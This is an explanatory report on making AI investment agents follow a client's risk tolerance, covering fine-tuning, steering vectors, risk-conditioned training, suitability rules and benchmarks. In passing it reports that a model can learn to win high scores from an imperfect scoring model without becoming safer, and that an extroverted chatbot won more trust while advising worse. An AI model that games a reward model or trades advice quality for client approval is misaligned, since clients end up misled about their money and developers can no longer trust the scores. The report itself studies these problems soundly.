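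A client may test an agent on a small account before handing over the full portfolio, as a risk-neutral hedge fund manager does in an example from Mikaelson and colleagues. Four current models became more cautious as stakes rose, so a good result on the small account wouldn't show that the agent suits the large one. Fine-tuning might remove this change if the training data covered both scales, but Wang and colleagues' lotteries only go up to an average of $1,000.

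Training can also have side effects. In all four of Dhoot and colleagues' models, character training increased the preference for immediate rewards over later ones. An investment agent with that preference could give poor advice about retirement savings even if its risk aversion were exactly right.

These experiments don't show whether a trained preference persists when the model reasons at length. Wang and colleagues limited answers to 50 tokens, and Buchanan and Foster's models chose with a single token. A reasoning model could start with the trained preference but, after calculating expected values, choose the option with the higher average. Buchanan and Foster list the effect of deliberation as an open question. Answering it would require refitting β to choices the trained model makes after long reasoning.

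### One trained model per user

A model that matches a client's utility function on new lotteries has adopted her risk tolerance only if the function describes her and the model applies it to her real decisions. The transfer experiments test the second condition, with mixed results. The first depends on how well her risk attitude can be measured. On Holt and Laury's list, seven safe choices place a client's risk-aversion coefficient anywhere between 0.68 and 0.97, a far wider range than Buchanan and Foster's 1% error on their higher target. More precise training would therefore do little for her until the measurement improves.

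The training takes little compute. Buchanan and Foster's two runs took 0.89 and 2.49 hours. Wang and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, their settings add about 42 million weights, or roughly 0.5% of the total. A firm could store a separate set for each client and load it when needed.

Testing would cost more than training. Dhoot and colleagues' results varied with the model family and the wording of the character description, so a firm couldn't assume that one client's training method would work for the next. It would have to test each version across formats, stakes and kinds of decision, and test again when the client's preferences changed or the firm moved to a newer base model. A few standard levels of risk tolerance, like the off-the-shelf agents that Clatterbuck and colleagues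 suggest, would be much easier to check.

A developer could also train one model that takes the risk level as an input. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) does this with a number between 0 and 1. The model learns to maximise the average reward over the worst share of its possible responses, and the number sets that share. At 0.2, only the worst fifth counts, which should make the model conservative. Higher values include better responses too. The responses changed in the expected direction at four levels that were not in the training data. However, risk here means the risk of a bad response, as scored by a reward model, rather than the risk of losing money. The experiment therefore supports the idea of a single adjustable model but doesn't show that its setting would match an investor's risk tolerance. Other controls work while a model is running and need no retraining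 for each new level.

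## Adjusting risk attitude while a model is running

A firm that trains separate weights for each client needs a lot of storage. At two bytes per weight, the 42 million extra weights in Wang and colleagues' setup take up about 84 MB, so a million clients would need 84 terabytes. The firm would also have to train another version whenever a client retires or opens a second account for a different purpose. With one adjustable model, it could store a single number per client and send it with each request. Developers can make a model adjustable by adding a steering vector to its internal activations, or by training it to respond to a risk level given at run time.

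### Mapping preferences with a Markov chain

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A steering vector is a list of the same length that the software adds to the activations. The hard part is finding a vector that changes risk-taking. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) looked for one in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models by Aligning Behavioral and Neural Representations*. They first mapped which gambles the model prefers, then searched its activations for a matching pattern.

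Every gamble in the map pays $0, $50 or $100, and the possible combinations of probabilities form a triangle. In each trial, the model chooses between two gambles. The next trial pairs the chosen gamble with a new one drawn at random from the whole triangle. The software shuffles the order and doesn't show the model its earlier choices. After 3,000 choices, the kept gambles cluster in the parts of the triangle that the model prefers.

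This sequence is a Markov chain, meaning that each step depends only on the current state. Let π(z) be the strength of the model's preference for gamble z, and suppose it accepts a new gamble z′ in place of z with probability

A(z′, z) = π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′))

Then π(z)A(z′, z) equals π(z)π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′)), which stays the same when z and z′ are swapped. If the chain visits gambles in proportion to π, moves from z to z′ are as common as moves back, so the proportions don't change. The chain approaches these proportions over time, so the share of time it spends near a gamble estimates π.

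Softmax over two options has the same form, with π(z) proportional to exp(u(z)/τ). The map should therefore reveal the model's logits, but only if a gamble's logit doesn't depend on its position. Buchanan and Foster found that position decided 18% of Gemma 2 9B's trade-offs between portfolios. Shuffling the order keeps this bias from favouring any particular gamble but makes the map flatter than the model's real preferences.

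Under expected utility theory, equally good gambles lie on straight, parallel lines on the map. This is because, if $0 has a utility of 0, $100 a utility of 1 and $50 a utility of s, a gamble's expected utility is its chance of $100 plus s times its chance of $50. Under prospect theory, the lines curve and fan out. Gemma's map resembled neither pattern. The comparison was visual and used one set of prospect theory parameters, so other parameters might have fitted better. But if no standard utility function describes the model, developers can't translate a steering strength into a CRRA coefficient.

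### From the map to a steering vector

Zhu and colleagues then showed Gemma the gambles one at a time, asked for a single word describing each one's appeal, and recorded the activations. They used lasso regression to predict a gamble's height on the map from these activations. Lasso penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to zero. The coefficients, scaled to a total length of 1, became the steering vector v. At run time, the software changes the activations h in one layer to

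h′ = h + c·v

A positive multiplier c should make the model bolder and a negative one more cautious. Zhu and colleagues used multipliers from −900 to 900.

They also built two vectors for comparison. For one, they replaced the map with the model's highest stated price for each gamble. For the other, they subtracted the average activations for words such as "safety" from those for words such as "danger".

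One weakness of the method is that the map measures the model's preference for a gamble, which depends on more than risk. A higher chance of $100, for example, makes a gamble more attractive to anyone. The vector might make all gambles more attractive to the model without changing how it weighs risk against return. Offering the steered model a choice between a sure $50 and a coin flip for $40 would help test this, because even a risk seeker should take the $50.

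### Effects on choices, ratings and text

The choice test had four questions. In one, the model chose between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a sure $3,000. In another, it chose between a 5% chance of $100 and a sure $5. The other two questions offered the same amounts as losses. Zhu and colleagues measured steerability as the average difference in the probability of choosing the risky option between multipliers of 900 and −900. A difference of 1 would mean complete control, and 0 would mean no control.

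The vectors based on the map and on stated prices moved choices in the intended directions, while the one based on words had little effect. The first two worked best at layer 39, close to the model's output. But Zhu and colleagues picked the best layer using the same four questions they used to measure the effect, so it may be smaller on new questions. Four questions are also too few to tell whether the model reached a particular level of risk aversion.

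In the second test, the model rated the risk of 150 activities, such as bungee jumping and betting on horses, from 1 to 7. The map-based vector changed the ratings more than the other vectors. Judging by the test statistics, its advantage over the price-based vector was about 1.3 standard deviations with negative multipliers but only 0.2 with positive ones. The map-based vector had its largest effect on ratings at layer 8, so the best layer for adjusting choices may not be the best for adjusting ratings.

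The vector also affected moral judgements. In the third test, Gemma completed sentences that began "I think" and named one of the activities. With a multiplier of 900, Gemma called stealing a cable TV connection "a slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts, and with −900 it called the same act "not ethical". Zhu and colleagues illustrate this test with word clouds and examples, which don't show how large the average change was.

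The method failed to change the choices of the smaller Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, which took the risky option every time. Zhu and colleagues call this a ceiling effect. A ceiling explains why positive steering had no effect, but not why negative steering also failed, since the model could have chosen the risky option less often. The model may have favoured the risky options so strongly that negative steering narrowed the logit gap without visibly changing the probabilities.

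### Smoother control than prompts

Developers can also steer a model's risk attitude with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the model's activations into thousands of features, ideally one per concept. Fan, Murugan and colleagues amplified two risk-related features in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026). The model chose between a sure 50 game tokens and a gamble with an even chance of a prize or nothing, with prizes ranging from 10 to 180 tokens. A risk-neutral chooser would switch to the gamble at a prize of 100 tokens. The table also gives the coefficient of constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) implied by each switching point.

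| Intervention | Prize at which the model began to gamble | CRRA coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | about 125 | 0.2 |
| Prompt: "barely risky" | about 125 | 0.2 |
| Prompt: "slightly risky" | 20–25 | none fits |
| Solved examples in the prompt | 97–101 | about 0 |
| Moderate amplification | about 75 | −0.7 |
| Stronger amplification | 65–70 | −1.6 to −1.1 |

The "slightly risky" prompt made the model give up a sure 50 tokens for a gamble on 20 or 25. This isn't risk seeking, because even the gamble's best outcome is worse than the sure amount. Changing the share of solved examples with the gamble as the answer made almost no difference. Amplifying the features produced intermediate levels of risk taking. However, every setting in the table that had a clear effect made the model bolder, and many clients will want it to be more cautious.

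In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025) did increase caution in the same Gemma model that Zhu and colleagues used. They amplified a feature for "avoidance and caution" while the model chose between an S&P 500 fund and US Treasuries. The probability of choosing Treasuries rose smoothly as they strengthened the feature. It jumped when they instead told the model to be 10%, 20% or 30% more risk-averse, and they found similar jumps in GPT-5.5.

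They then offered two projects with identical risk, one worth $12 million and the other $7 million. Risk aversion shouldn't affect this choice, and the model chose the $12 million project at every feature strength. But as prompts became more cautious, it eventually chose the $7 million one. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the prompts' side effects on other concepts. In the choice between stocks and Treasuries, the largest such side effect was about half the size of the prompt's effect on risk aversion.

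The comparison is somewhat unfair to prompting, because "20% more risk-averse" has no exact meaning. The right setting is easier to find when risk aversion changes smoothly with the setting, but neither study checked its settings against the level of risk aversion a client requested.

### Whether a vector works in other tasks

A pattern in a model's activations can reflect something about risk without controlling the model's choices. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that distinguishes settled gains and losses from those still on paper, a difference that affects how much risk people take next. Adding this direction barely changed the model's bets, and the median change was zero. On a scale up to 1,000 Swiss francs, the average bet rose by 7 francs at a strength of 50 and by 12 at −50, although opposite strengths should have had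 opposite effects.

Their direction represents one influence on risk-taking, not risk attitude itself, so this doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues' results. But it does mean developers have to test a vector on the decisions they want to control. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) reports that researchers could read signs of risk from models' activations in three tasks, but needed a different rule for each. A vector from lotteries may therefore work poorly on portfolios. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) similarly finds that 36 vectors for other traits had much weaker effects on summaries and emails than on the kind of prompts they came from.

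Strong steering could also change choices simply by disrupting the model. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) controls for this by also steering with a random vector of the same size. The preference vector moved the probability that a Gemma model would choose a given task from about 1% to 99%, while the random vector had no effect. Zhu and colleagues compared their vectors with each other but not with a random one.

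### Training a model to accept a risk level

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* builds the adjustable setting into training. It uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. If ten equally likely responses score −6, 2, 5, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9 and 9, their overall mean is 6, the mean of the worst half is 3.2, and the mean of the worst fifth is −2. A model trained with a small α therefore has to improve its worst responses, even if its average score falls.

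Training uses an equivalent formula:

CVaR = max over η of [η − (1/α) × average of max(η − Z, 0)]

Z is the score, and scores below the threshold η count as bad. In the example, α is 0.2 and η is 2, so only the score of −6 falls below the threshold, by 8. The average shortfall is 0.8, and 2 − 0.8/0.2 is again −2. A small extra network learns to predict the threshold for each prompt and risk level.

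The researchers trained on levels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and tested the levels in between. They compared two ways of supplying α. One states it in the prompt, with a short explanation. The other feeds it into the weights:

W(α) = W₀ + m₁(α)Δ₁ + … + m₅(α)Δ₅

W₀ is an original weight matrix, the Δ terms are learned changes to it, and another small network turns α into the mixing weights m. In Pythia-70M, a very small open model, this method increased the number of weights by about 1% and took about as long to train as the prompt version.

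Feeding the level into the weights worked better than stating it in the prompt. On a harmfulness test where higher scores are safer, Pythia-70M scored 8.54 to 9.19 at the four new levels with the first method and 0.98 to 1.63 with the second. But most of that gap probably comes from safety training, which the prompted model had not received. In a fairer comparison, a model trained with the level in its prompt still did worse overall.

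The setting controlled how bad the worst responses were. In a test that varied the setting but always scored the worst fifth of responses, their average fell from 8.55 at a setting of 0.16 to 7.12 at 0.34 and 6.12 at 0.46. The adjustable model also scored high at all four levels, but that doesn't prove the setting does anything, because a model trained only at 0.1 scored within 0.06 points of it at every level.

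### What a financial version would need

This training controls rare harmful responses, not the risk to a user's money. The calculation uses scores for different responses to the same prompt, which vary with the model's wording, not with the market. If a model always recommends the same speculative stock and the scoring model gives that answer an 8, its CVaR is 8 at every level, however much the user could lose.

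A financial version would have to calculate CVaR from the client's possible gains and losses under each decision. It would also need a way to choose α for each client. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* leaves this as an open problem but mentions estimating α from a person's past choices as one option.

A CRRA coefficient doesn't convert into a fixed α. For an even chance of $50 or $150, an α of two thirds and a coefficient of 2 both give a value of $75. But if the chance of $50 falls to 10%, the same α gives $135 and the same coefficient gives $125. Developers would therefore have to show that one setting matches the client's choices across many investments, including some they didn't use to choose the setting.

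### Compared with prompting

Customers of proprietary models usually have to rely on prompting, because steering requires access to activations and risk-conditioned training requires access to weights. Developers of these models could offer a risk setting, just as many already offer a temperature setting.

Steering currently has the best evidence for making fine adjustments to financial choices, but its side effects are harder to predict. A service might also steer for brevity or tone, and *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* finds that responses become less coherent as developers combine more vectors. A weakness of risk-conditioned training is that a model can learn to get high scores from an imperfect scoring model without becoming safer.

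Prompts seem the easiest to audit, because anyone who reads the log can see that the agent was supposed to be cautious. A steering vector leaves no trace in the conversation, so a firm that uses one would have to record the vector, layer and multiplier for every decision. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* recommends logging the chosen levels and limiting users to a range that the developer has tested. But an auditor can't tell from a logged number or the word "cautious" how much risk the agent would accept, and would still have to test the model at that setting.

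## Risk tolerance, risk capacity and suitable investment advice

Prompts, training and steering can change how much risk a model takes, but someone still has to work out how much risk suits the client, which isn't always the amount she asks for. Suppose a client has $60,000, describes herself as an aggressive investor, and will need $50,000 in a year for a house deposit. If she held Schwab's aggressive portfolio and it repeated its worst loss from 1970 to 2014, she would have $33,360 left. The moderate portfolio's worst loss would leave her with $40,620. Only the conservative portfolio would leave enough for the deposit, at $51,600.

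Her risk tolerance is high, but her risk capacity is only $10,000, about 17% of her savings. Suitable advice has to respect both. One simple method is to calculate a limit from each and use the lower one. If her CRRA coefficient is 1.5 and stocks are expected to return 5 percentage points a year more than cash, with a standard deviation of 18%, the standard formula gives an allocation of 100% stocks. But if stocks could lose half their value within a year, she can afford to hold only $20,000 of them, a third of her savings.

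### The legal standard

Regulators expect advisers to consider both risk tolerance and risk capacity. Under the suitability rule of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a firm that gives investment advice or manages portfolios must find out about the client's knowledge and experience, her financial situation (including her ability to bear losses) and her objectives (including her risk tolerance). The firm may then recommend only what is suitable for her.

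FINRA, which regulates brokers in the United States, uses "risk tolerance" more broadly, to mean a customer's ability and willingness to lose money in return for higher potential gains. Its suitability guidance treats her time horizon and need for ready cash as separate parts of her profile. The suitability rule doesn't apply to recommendations covered by Regulation Best Interest, a Securities and Exchange Commission rule for brokers who advise retail customers, but the guidance is still useful for a case like the house buyer's. If a customer's objectives seem inconsistent, the firm should clarify and, if necessary, reconcile them. It may not be able to rely on her answers alone if there are signs that they are inaccurate, and it can't make assumptions about facts she declines to provide.

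### Inferring a client's risk tolerance

Many clients never state a risk tolerance, so a model may have to infer one. *Evaluating AI for Finance* tests this with FinRiskEval, a set of 1,720 invented investor profiles. Each of 40 names appears in 43 profiles, and the names include two men's and two women's names from each of ten countries. The correct score is the sum of points for 16 features, such as age, debt and investment knowledge. Scores from −14 to 5 count as conservative, 6 to 15 as moderate and 16 to 28 as aggressive. The table shows the average scores that eight models gave to the profiles in each band.

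| Model | Conservative (target −5) | Moderate (target 10) | Aggressive (target 21.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o | 2.3 | 11.8 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.1 | 12.0 | 21.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.5 | 12.5 | 21.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.9 | 14.9 | 22.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.3 | 12.9 | 21.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 6.5 | 14.2 | 21.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.7 | 14.2 | 21.9 |

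All eight models were close to the target for aggressive investors and well above it for conservative ones. GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small gave the average conservative investor a moderate score. Scoring too high is more dangerous than scoring too low because it exposes cautious people to losses they may not accept or be able to afford.

However, the gaps probably overstate the errors, because each target is roughly the midpoint of its band rather than the average correct score of the profiles in it. Few investors would have the worst possible result on nearly every feature, so the conservative profiles may cluster near the top of their band.

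FinRiskEval also tests inference less than its purpose suggests, because the prompt includes the scoring system. The prompt leaves out many of the cut-offs, though. For example, it lists 2, 1 or 0 points for age but not which ages earn each score. Much of the task is therefore to guess the missing cut-offs and add up the points.

Even a perfect score on this test wouldn't guarantee suitable advice, because an investor's strengths in one area can offset a disqualifying weakness in another. A time horizon of more than 15 years earns 2 points and a short one earns 0. An investor who needed all her money next year but had the best result on everything else would score 26, well inside the aggressive band.

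The researchers conclude that none of the models treats countries and genders consistently, but the differences are small. Averaged over the three bands, GPT-4o's scores ranged from 10.94 for Chinese profiles to 11.96 for Indonesian ones, on a scale that spans 42 points. The researchers say that GPT-4o gives higher scores to Nigerian profiles, but Nigeria's average of 11.63 was the fifth highest of the ten countries, below those of Sweden and the United States. Most gaps between men and women were under a point, and their direction varied by country and model. The researchers didn't test whether gaps of this size could be due to chance.

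Hens and Nordlie (2024) compared risk profiles from ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard with bank experts' profiles of the same clients. For half of the clients, the profiles showed no statistically significant difference, and the differences had little economic importance overall. Comparison with experts is a more practical test than a point system, although experts can also misjudge a client.

In both studies the models received finished descriptions of the clients, whereas a real adviser has to learn the facts through conversation. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) cites a study by Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) in which people talked to chatbot advisers. The chatbots were as good as human advisers at finding out what clients wanted. But when a chatbot got a client's preferences wrong, its advice either had little effect or steered the client toward unsuitable assets.

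The participants were more satisfied with an extroverted chatbot and trusted it more, even though it gave worse advice. High client ratings are therefore weak evidence that advice is suitable, and a firm that trains its adviser to earn high ratings could make the advice worse.

### What determines the recommended portfolio

A model may have all the relevant facts about a client and still base its advice on only one or two. Ross and Lo call this heuristic collapse. To look for it, they asked GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 to advise 1,000 invented clients. Each profile gave the client's age, income, savings, debt, dependants, education, marital status, investment experience, investment timeline and risk tolerance, which ranged from conservative to aggressive. The models divided each client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency, and explained their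 choices.

Ross and Lo generated the clients with Latin hypercube sampling, which covers the full range of every characteristic and combines the values almost independently. Older people usually have more savings, making it hard to tell whether an adviser is responding to age or to wealth. Among these clients, the correlations between age, income and savings were all below 0.07, so Ross and Lo could separate the effects.

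They then trained a surrogate, a simpler statistical model that predicts the language model's allocations from the client's profile. For each asset class, they used either ridge regression or a random forest, whichever predicted better. Ridge regression is a form of linear regression that keeps the coefficients small. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits the clients into groups with similar allocations, for example by separating aggressive investors from everyone else. A characteristic gets more weight the more its splits improve the predictions.

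The weights s add up to 1, and the concentration index is the sum of their squares:

FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

FC would be 0.1 if ten characteristics were equally important and 1 if a single characteristic determined everything. For GPT-4o's allocation to stocks, FC was 0.78, and the surrogate explained 88% of the variation. The 88% matters because the surrogate's weights reveal little about a language model whose choices it can't predict.

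The table shows how much weight the client's stated risk tolerance had, first without web search and then when the model had to search the web before answering.

| Model | Stocks | Stocks, with search | Bonds | Bonds, with search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% | 57.6% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% | 38.9% | 45.5% |
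| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% | 51.9% | 43.1% |

Ross and Lo say that the client's stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the weight across most models and that GPT-5.4 spread its weight more evenly. In their detailed results, however, the figures for stocks start at 53.5%, and GPT-5.4 Mini relied on stated tolerance slightly less than GPT-5.4 did. GPT-5.4 stands out more in its allocation to cash and savings, where the client's liquid assets had the most weight, at 29.8%. In GPT-4o's allocation to cash and savings, stated tolerance still had 82.4% of the weight.

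Web search helped in some cases but not others. It halved the weight of stated tolerance in GPT-4o's cash allocation, to 42.1%, but increased it in GPT-5.4 Mini's allocations to stocks and bonds. Ross and Lo report that search raised the concentration index for GPT-4o's stock allocation by 16%, but this is probably a sign error. The largest weight was 80.8%, which implies an index of about 0.66, 16% lower than without search.

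Search also made the portfolios more diversified but, in three of the four models, more alike across clients. Ross and Lo measured the overlap between clients' portfolios on a scale from 0 (no shared products) to 1 (identical portfolios). For GPT-5.4, the average overlap rose from 0.36 to 0.43. Yet when Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro compared GPT-5.4's explanations, they usually rated the ones written after a search as more specific and thorough. A more detailed explanation can therefore come with a less personal portfolio, and a client who reads only her own advice cannot tell. When the prompt only encouraged searching, the models ran a search for only 0.7% of profiles.

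### Whether stated tolerance should dominate

Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* and also found that the advice followed stated risk tolerance. Ross and Lo report that Fieberg and colleagues consider this broadly appropriate under modern portfolio theory. In the simplest version of that theory, all investors hold the same mix of risky assets and differ only in how much of their money they put into it.

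The standard formula for the stock share supports this reading, because it doesn't include the investor's age, income or time horizon. An adviser who followed it exactly would have a concentration index of 1. A high index therefore doesn't prove that advice is bad, although Ross and Lo's term "heuristic collapse" implies that it is.

Ross and Lo reply that what people say about their risk tolerance is an unreliable measure of it. Investors overstate it when markets are rising and understate it after losses, and they often give a different answer when asked the same question again. More fundamentally, suitability depends on capacity as well as willingness. The formula leaves out capacity because it assumes that the investor has no wages and no large bill due on a fixed date. The house buyer has both a job and a deadline, so the formula gives her the wrong answer even if her CRRA coefficient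 is right.

The right weight for risk capacity depends on how often it limits what a client can do. Suppose an adviser recommends 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% in stocks for the four levels of risk tolerance, but never more than 20% for the quarter of clients with the shortest timeline. Tolerance would then account for 52% to 69% of the variation in stock allocations, and the timeline would account for the rest. The exact split depends on how the surrogate divides their joint effect.

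GPT-4o's 88% is too high for an adviser like that, but the figures for the three GPT-5.4 models are not, so those models could be limiting risk sensibly for clients who need their money soon. The weights don't show whether they are, because Ross and Lo give a figure only for the leading characteristic in each asset class. Their shortest timeline of one to five years also groups the house buyer with people who can wait much longer.

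An older paper, *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice* (Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich, 2023), found that GPT-4's portfolios reflected risk tolerance and risk capacity but were "rather insensitive to the investment horizon". Such a model might respond to the house buyer's income and savings but overlook how soon the buyer needs the money, which matters most.

### Lifetime advice from real prompts

Ross and Lo's models received complete profiles, but people who ask a chatbot for advice give it much less information. In *AI Financial Advice*, 952 US adults described their finances to a chatbot and asked how much to spend and how to invest. Their descriptions averaged 43 words, and about a third included a dollar amount. Only 6% of people mentioned liquidity (ready access to cash) in any of their prompts.

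For each year of a simulated life, from age 22 to 89, the researchers took a prompt from someone of similar age, income and employment status, inserted the simulated person's figures, and sent it to GPT-5.2. They converted the answer into amounts to spend, save and invest, then drew that year's wages and market returns at random.

GPT-5.2 partly compensated for what people left out of their prompts. It mentioned liquidity in 83% of its answers, usually by advising people to build an emergency fund, and it often advised young people with few savings to do this before buying stocks. This shows that a model can adjust for risk capacity without being asked, even when a client's prompt barely mentions it.

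The researchers summarised the advice by finding the CRRA coefficient that would make a standard life-cycle model choose similar savings and stock shares. It was 5.2 for GPT-5.2 and 5.1 for Gemini 3 Flash. Higher coefficients mean more risk aversion, and both are far above the values below 1 that Song and colleagues estimated for people choosing between lotteries. However, the life-cycle model includes future wages, which are usually steadier than stock returns. Someone with decades of wages ahead can take the risk of holding a lot of stocks, so only a very risk-averse worker would stop at the average of 65% that GPT-5.2 recommended.

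If the calculation leaves out wages and uses the same assumptions about stocks as for the house buyer, the standard formula gives a 65% stock share at a coefficient of only about 2.4. The same portfolio can therefore look moderately or extremely cautious, depending on how much of the client's capacity the calculation includes.

The researchers then repeated the simulation with prompts from particular groups, keeping wages and market returns the same.

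| Prompts from | Compared with prompts from | Share in risky assets | Wealth at age 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | Men | 3.5 points lower | 4.1% lower |
| People with low financial literacy | People with high financial literacy | 2.4 points lower | 4.1% lower |
| People who had not used AI for financial advice | People who had | No clear difference | 5.7% lower |

In the first two comparisons, the wealth gap came from lower stock shares. In the third, it came from advice to save less.

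To find out why women got more cautious advice, the researchers took the 83% of prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. Regardless of the label, prompts written by women led to a risky share 0.92 percentage points lower than prompts written by men. The female label lowered the share by another 0.54 points, whoever had written the prompt. About two thirds of the gap in these prompts therefore came from what people wrote, and one third from how the model responded to the stated gender.

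The larger part may be an appropriate response to real differences in what people wanted, since men mentioned stocks and investment strategies more often, while women more often mentioned debt and bank deposits. The analysis compares people of similar age, income and employment status but not similar risk tolerance, so it can't show whether the women got less stock than they would have chosen. The same problem affects the comparison by financial literacy. Someone who doesn't know the vocabulary of investing may still be willing to take risks, and if so, a model that treats her plain wording as a sign of caution would recommend a portfolio that is too conservative for her.

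The effect of the label is easier to judge because everything else in the prompt stayed the same. The label reduced the recommended amount in risky assets by $540 for every $100,000 invested, a small effect and much weaker than the gender effects in some experiments with personas. The researchers note that it might reflect a reasonable guess about women's needs or a stereotype from the training data.

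The researchers also wrote a detailed prompt that gave the person's full finances, stated expected returns and asked for professional advice. It led to steadier spending over a lifetime but a similar share of the portfolio in stocks. With either kind of prompt, that share rose and fell almost one for one with the market, probably because the advice was mostly about where to put new savings. A portfolio that matched the person's risk tolerance at first could therefore become too risky after a few years of rising stock prices.

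### Past choices and long-term preferences

An agent with access to a client's trading history could infer her risk tolerance from what she has done. But people make hasty trades, and an agent that copies them would repeat their mistakes. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Conv-FinRe*, try to separate predicting a client's next choice from serving her underlying preferences. Ten people used a trading simulator based on 30 days of real prices for ten large US stocks, and the benchmark includes 23 decisions from each of them. For every person, the researchers estimated a utility function for stocks:

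U = m − a·v − b·d

Here m is a stock's average return over the past seven days, v is the variance of those returns, and d is the largest fall from a peak. All three are relative to the other stocks. The number a measures the person's dislike of volatility, and b measures her dislike of losses. Both are set to the values that best explain her choices.

Seven language models then read simulated conversations based on each person's profile and earlier decisions. The conversations included suggestions from three advisers. One ranked stocks by the person's estimated utility, one by recent returns and one by risk alone. Each model then produced its own ranking. The table shows how well the models' rankings matched the estimated utility, where 1 is a perfect match, and how often a model's top stock was the one the person actually bought.

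| Model | Match with estimated utility | Top stock was the person's choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.97 | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 42% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.94 | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.94 | 29% |
| XuanYuan3-70B | 0.92 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.92 | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| Random ranking | 0.73 | 10% |

XuanYuan3, a version of Llama 3 trained for finance, was the best at predicting what people would buy but among the worst at matching their estimated preferences. Access to the earlier conversation worsened that match for XuanYuan3 and Qwen2.5 but improved it for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3. The same trading history can therefore help one model identify a client's preferences and lead another to copy her past choices.

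The distinction is important, but the benchmark is a weak test of whether a model serves long-term preferences, because it estimates these supposedly stable preferences from the same few weeks of choices that the models are not supposed to copy. Participants rated short descriptions of their estimated preferences as accurate, at 7.8 out of 9 on average, but they may have recognised their recent behaviour without wanting an adviser to follow those descriptions for decades.

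The utility function also gives higher scores to stocks that have just gone up, because it measures return over the last week. Llama-3.3's rankings had a correlation of 0.74 with estimated utility and 0.73 with recent returns, but only 0.17 with the ranking by risk. A model that ranked stocks by last week's return could therefore get a high score while making little use of the client's risk tolerance.

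### When to follow the client's stated tolerance

An adviser should follow a client's stated risk tolerance when the client can afford any of the reasonable options. A 30-year-old with a secure job, an emergency fund and no plans to touch her retirement savings could hold 50% or 80% of them in stocks. The better choice depends mostly on how she feels about risk, and an adviser would serve her badly by overriding her stated preference because of her past trades.

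Following the house buyer's stated tolerance could leave her unable to buy the house. Her capacity should set an upper limit on risk, but it shouldn't be a target. A rich client who asks for a cautious portfolio can afford to take more risk, and her adviser can show her how much her caution is likely to cost by the time she retires. If she still prefers it, the adviser shouldn't overrule her just because she can bear losses.

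The house buyer may also have meant "aggressive" to apply to her retirement savings, or she might never have worked out what a bad year would do to her deposit. An adviser could ask whether she would still want the portfolio knowing that her $60,000 could fall to $33,000 before she has to pay. FINRA allows a customer to have different profiles for different accounts, so she could keep an aggressive retirement account and a cautious house fund. The firm couldn't then use the retirement account's profile to justify a risky recommendation for the house fund.

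Developers can test whether a model handles this conflict by changing one fact at a time. If the client still calls herself aggressive but needs the money in one year instead of 30, the model should recommend a much smaller share in stocks. If she also has another $500,000 in the bank, enough to pay the deposit whatever happens to the portfolio, the recommended share should rise again.

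## What following a risk tolerance means over many decisions

A client who hands her savings to an agent for a year cares about how much she has at the end, and the agent may make dozens of decisions before then. Plan-level adherence means keeping the total risk of those decisions within what she accepts. An agent can fail at this even if she would have approved each decision on its own. Because prices and her wealth change during the year, the agent often has to change what it does to keep to the same risk tolerance.

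### How small risks add up

Suppose the client accepts a 10% chance of a severe loss within a year, meaning a fifth of her savings. Her agent makes one decision a month, and each carries a 2% chance of such a loss. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one severe loss is

1 − (1 − 0.02)¹² = 21.5%

This is more than twice her limit, but an agent that compared each month's 2% risk with the 10% limit would find nothing wrong all year. To stay within 10% for the year, the monthly risk can be at most 1 − 0.9^(1/12), or about 0.87%. A 10% risk every year compounds to about 65% over ten years, so a limit of "a 10% chance" is incomplete unless the client names the period it covers.

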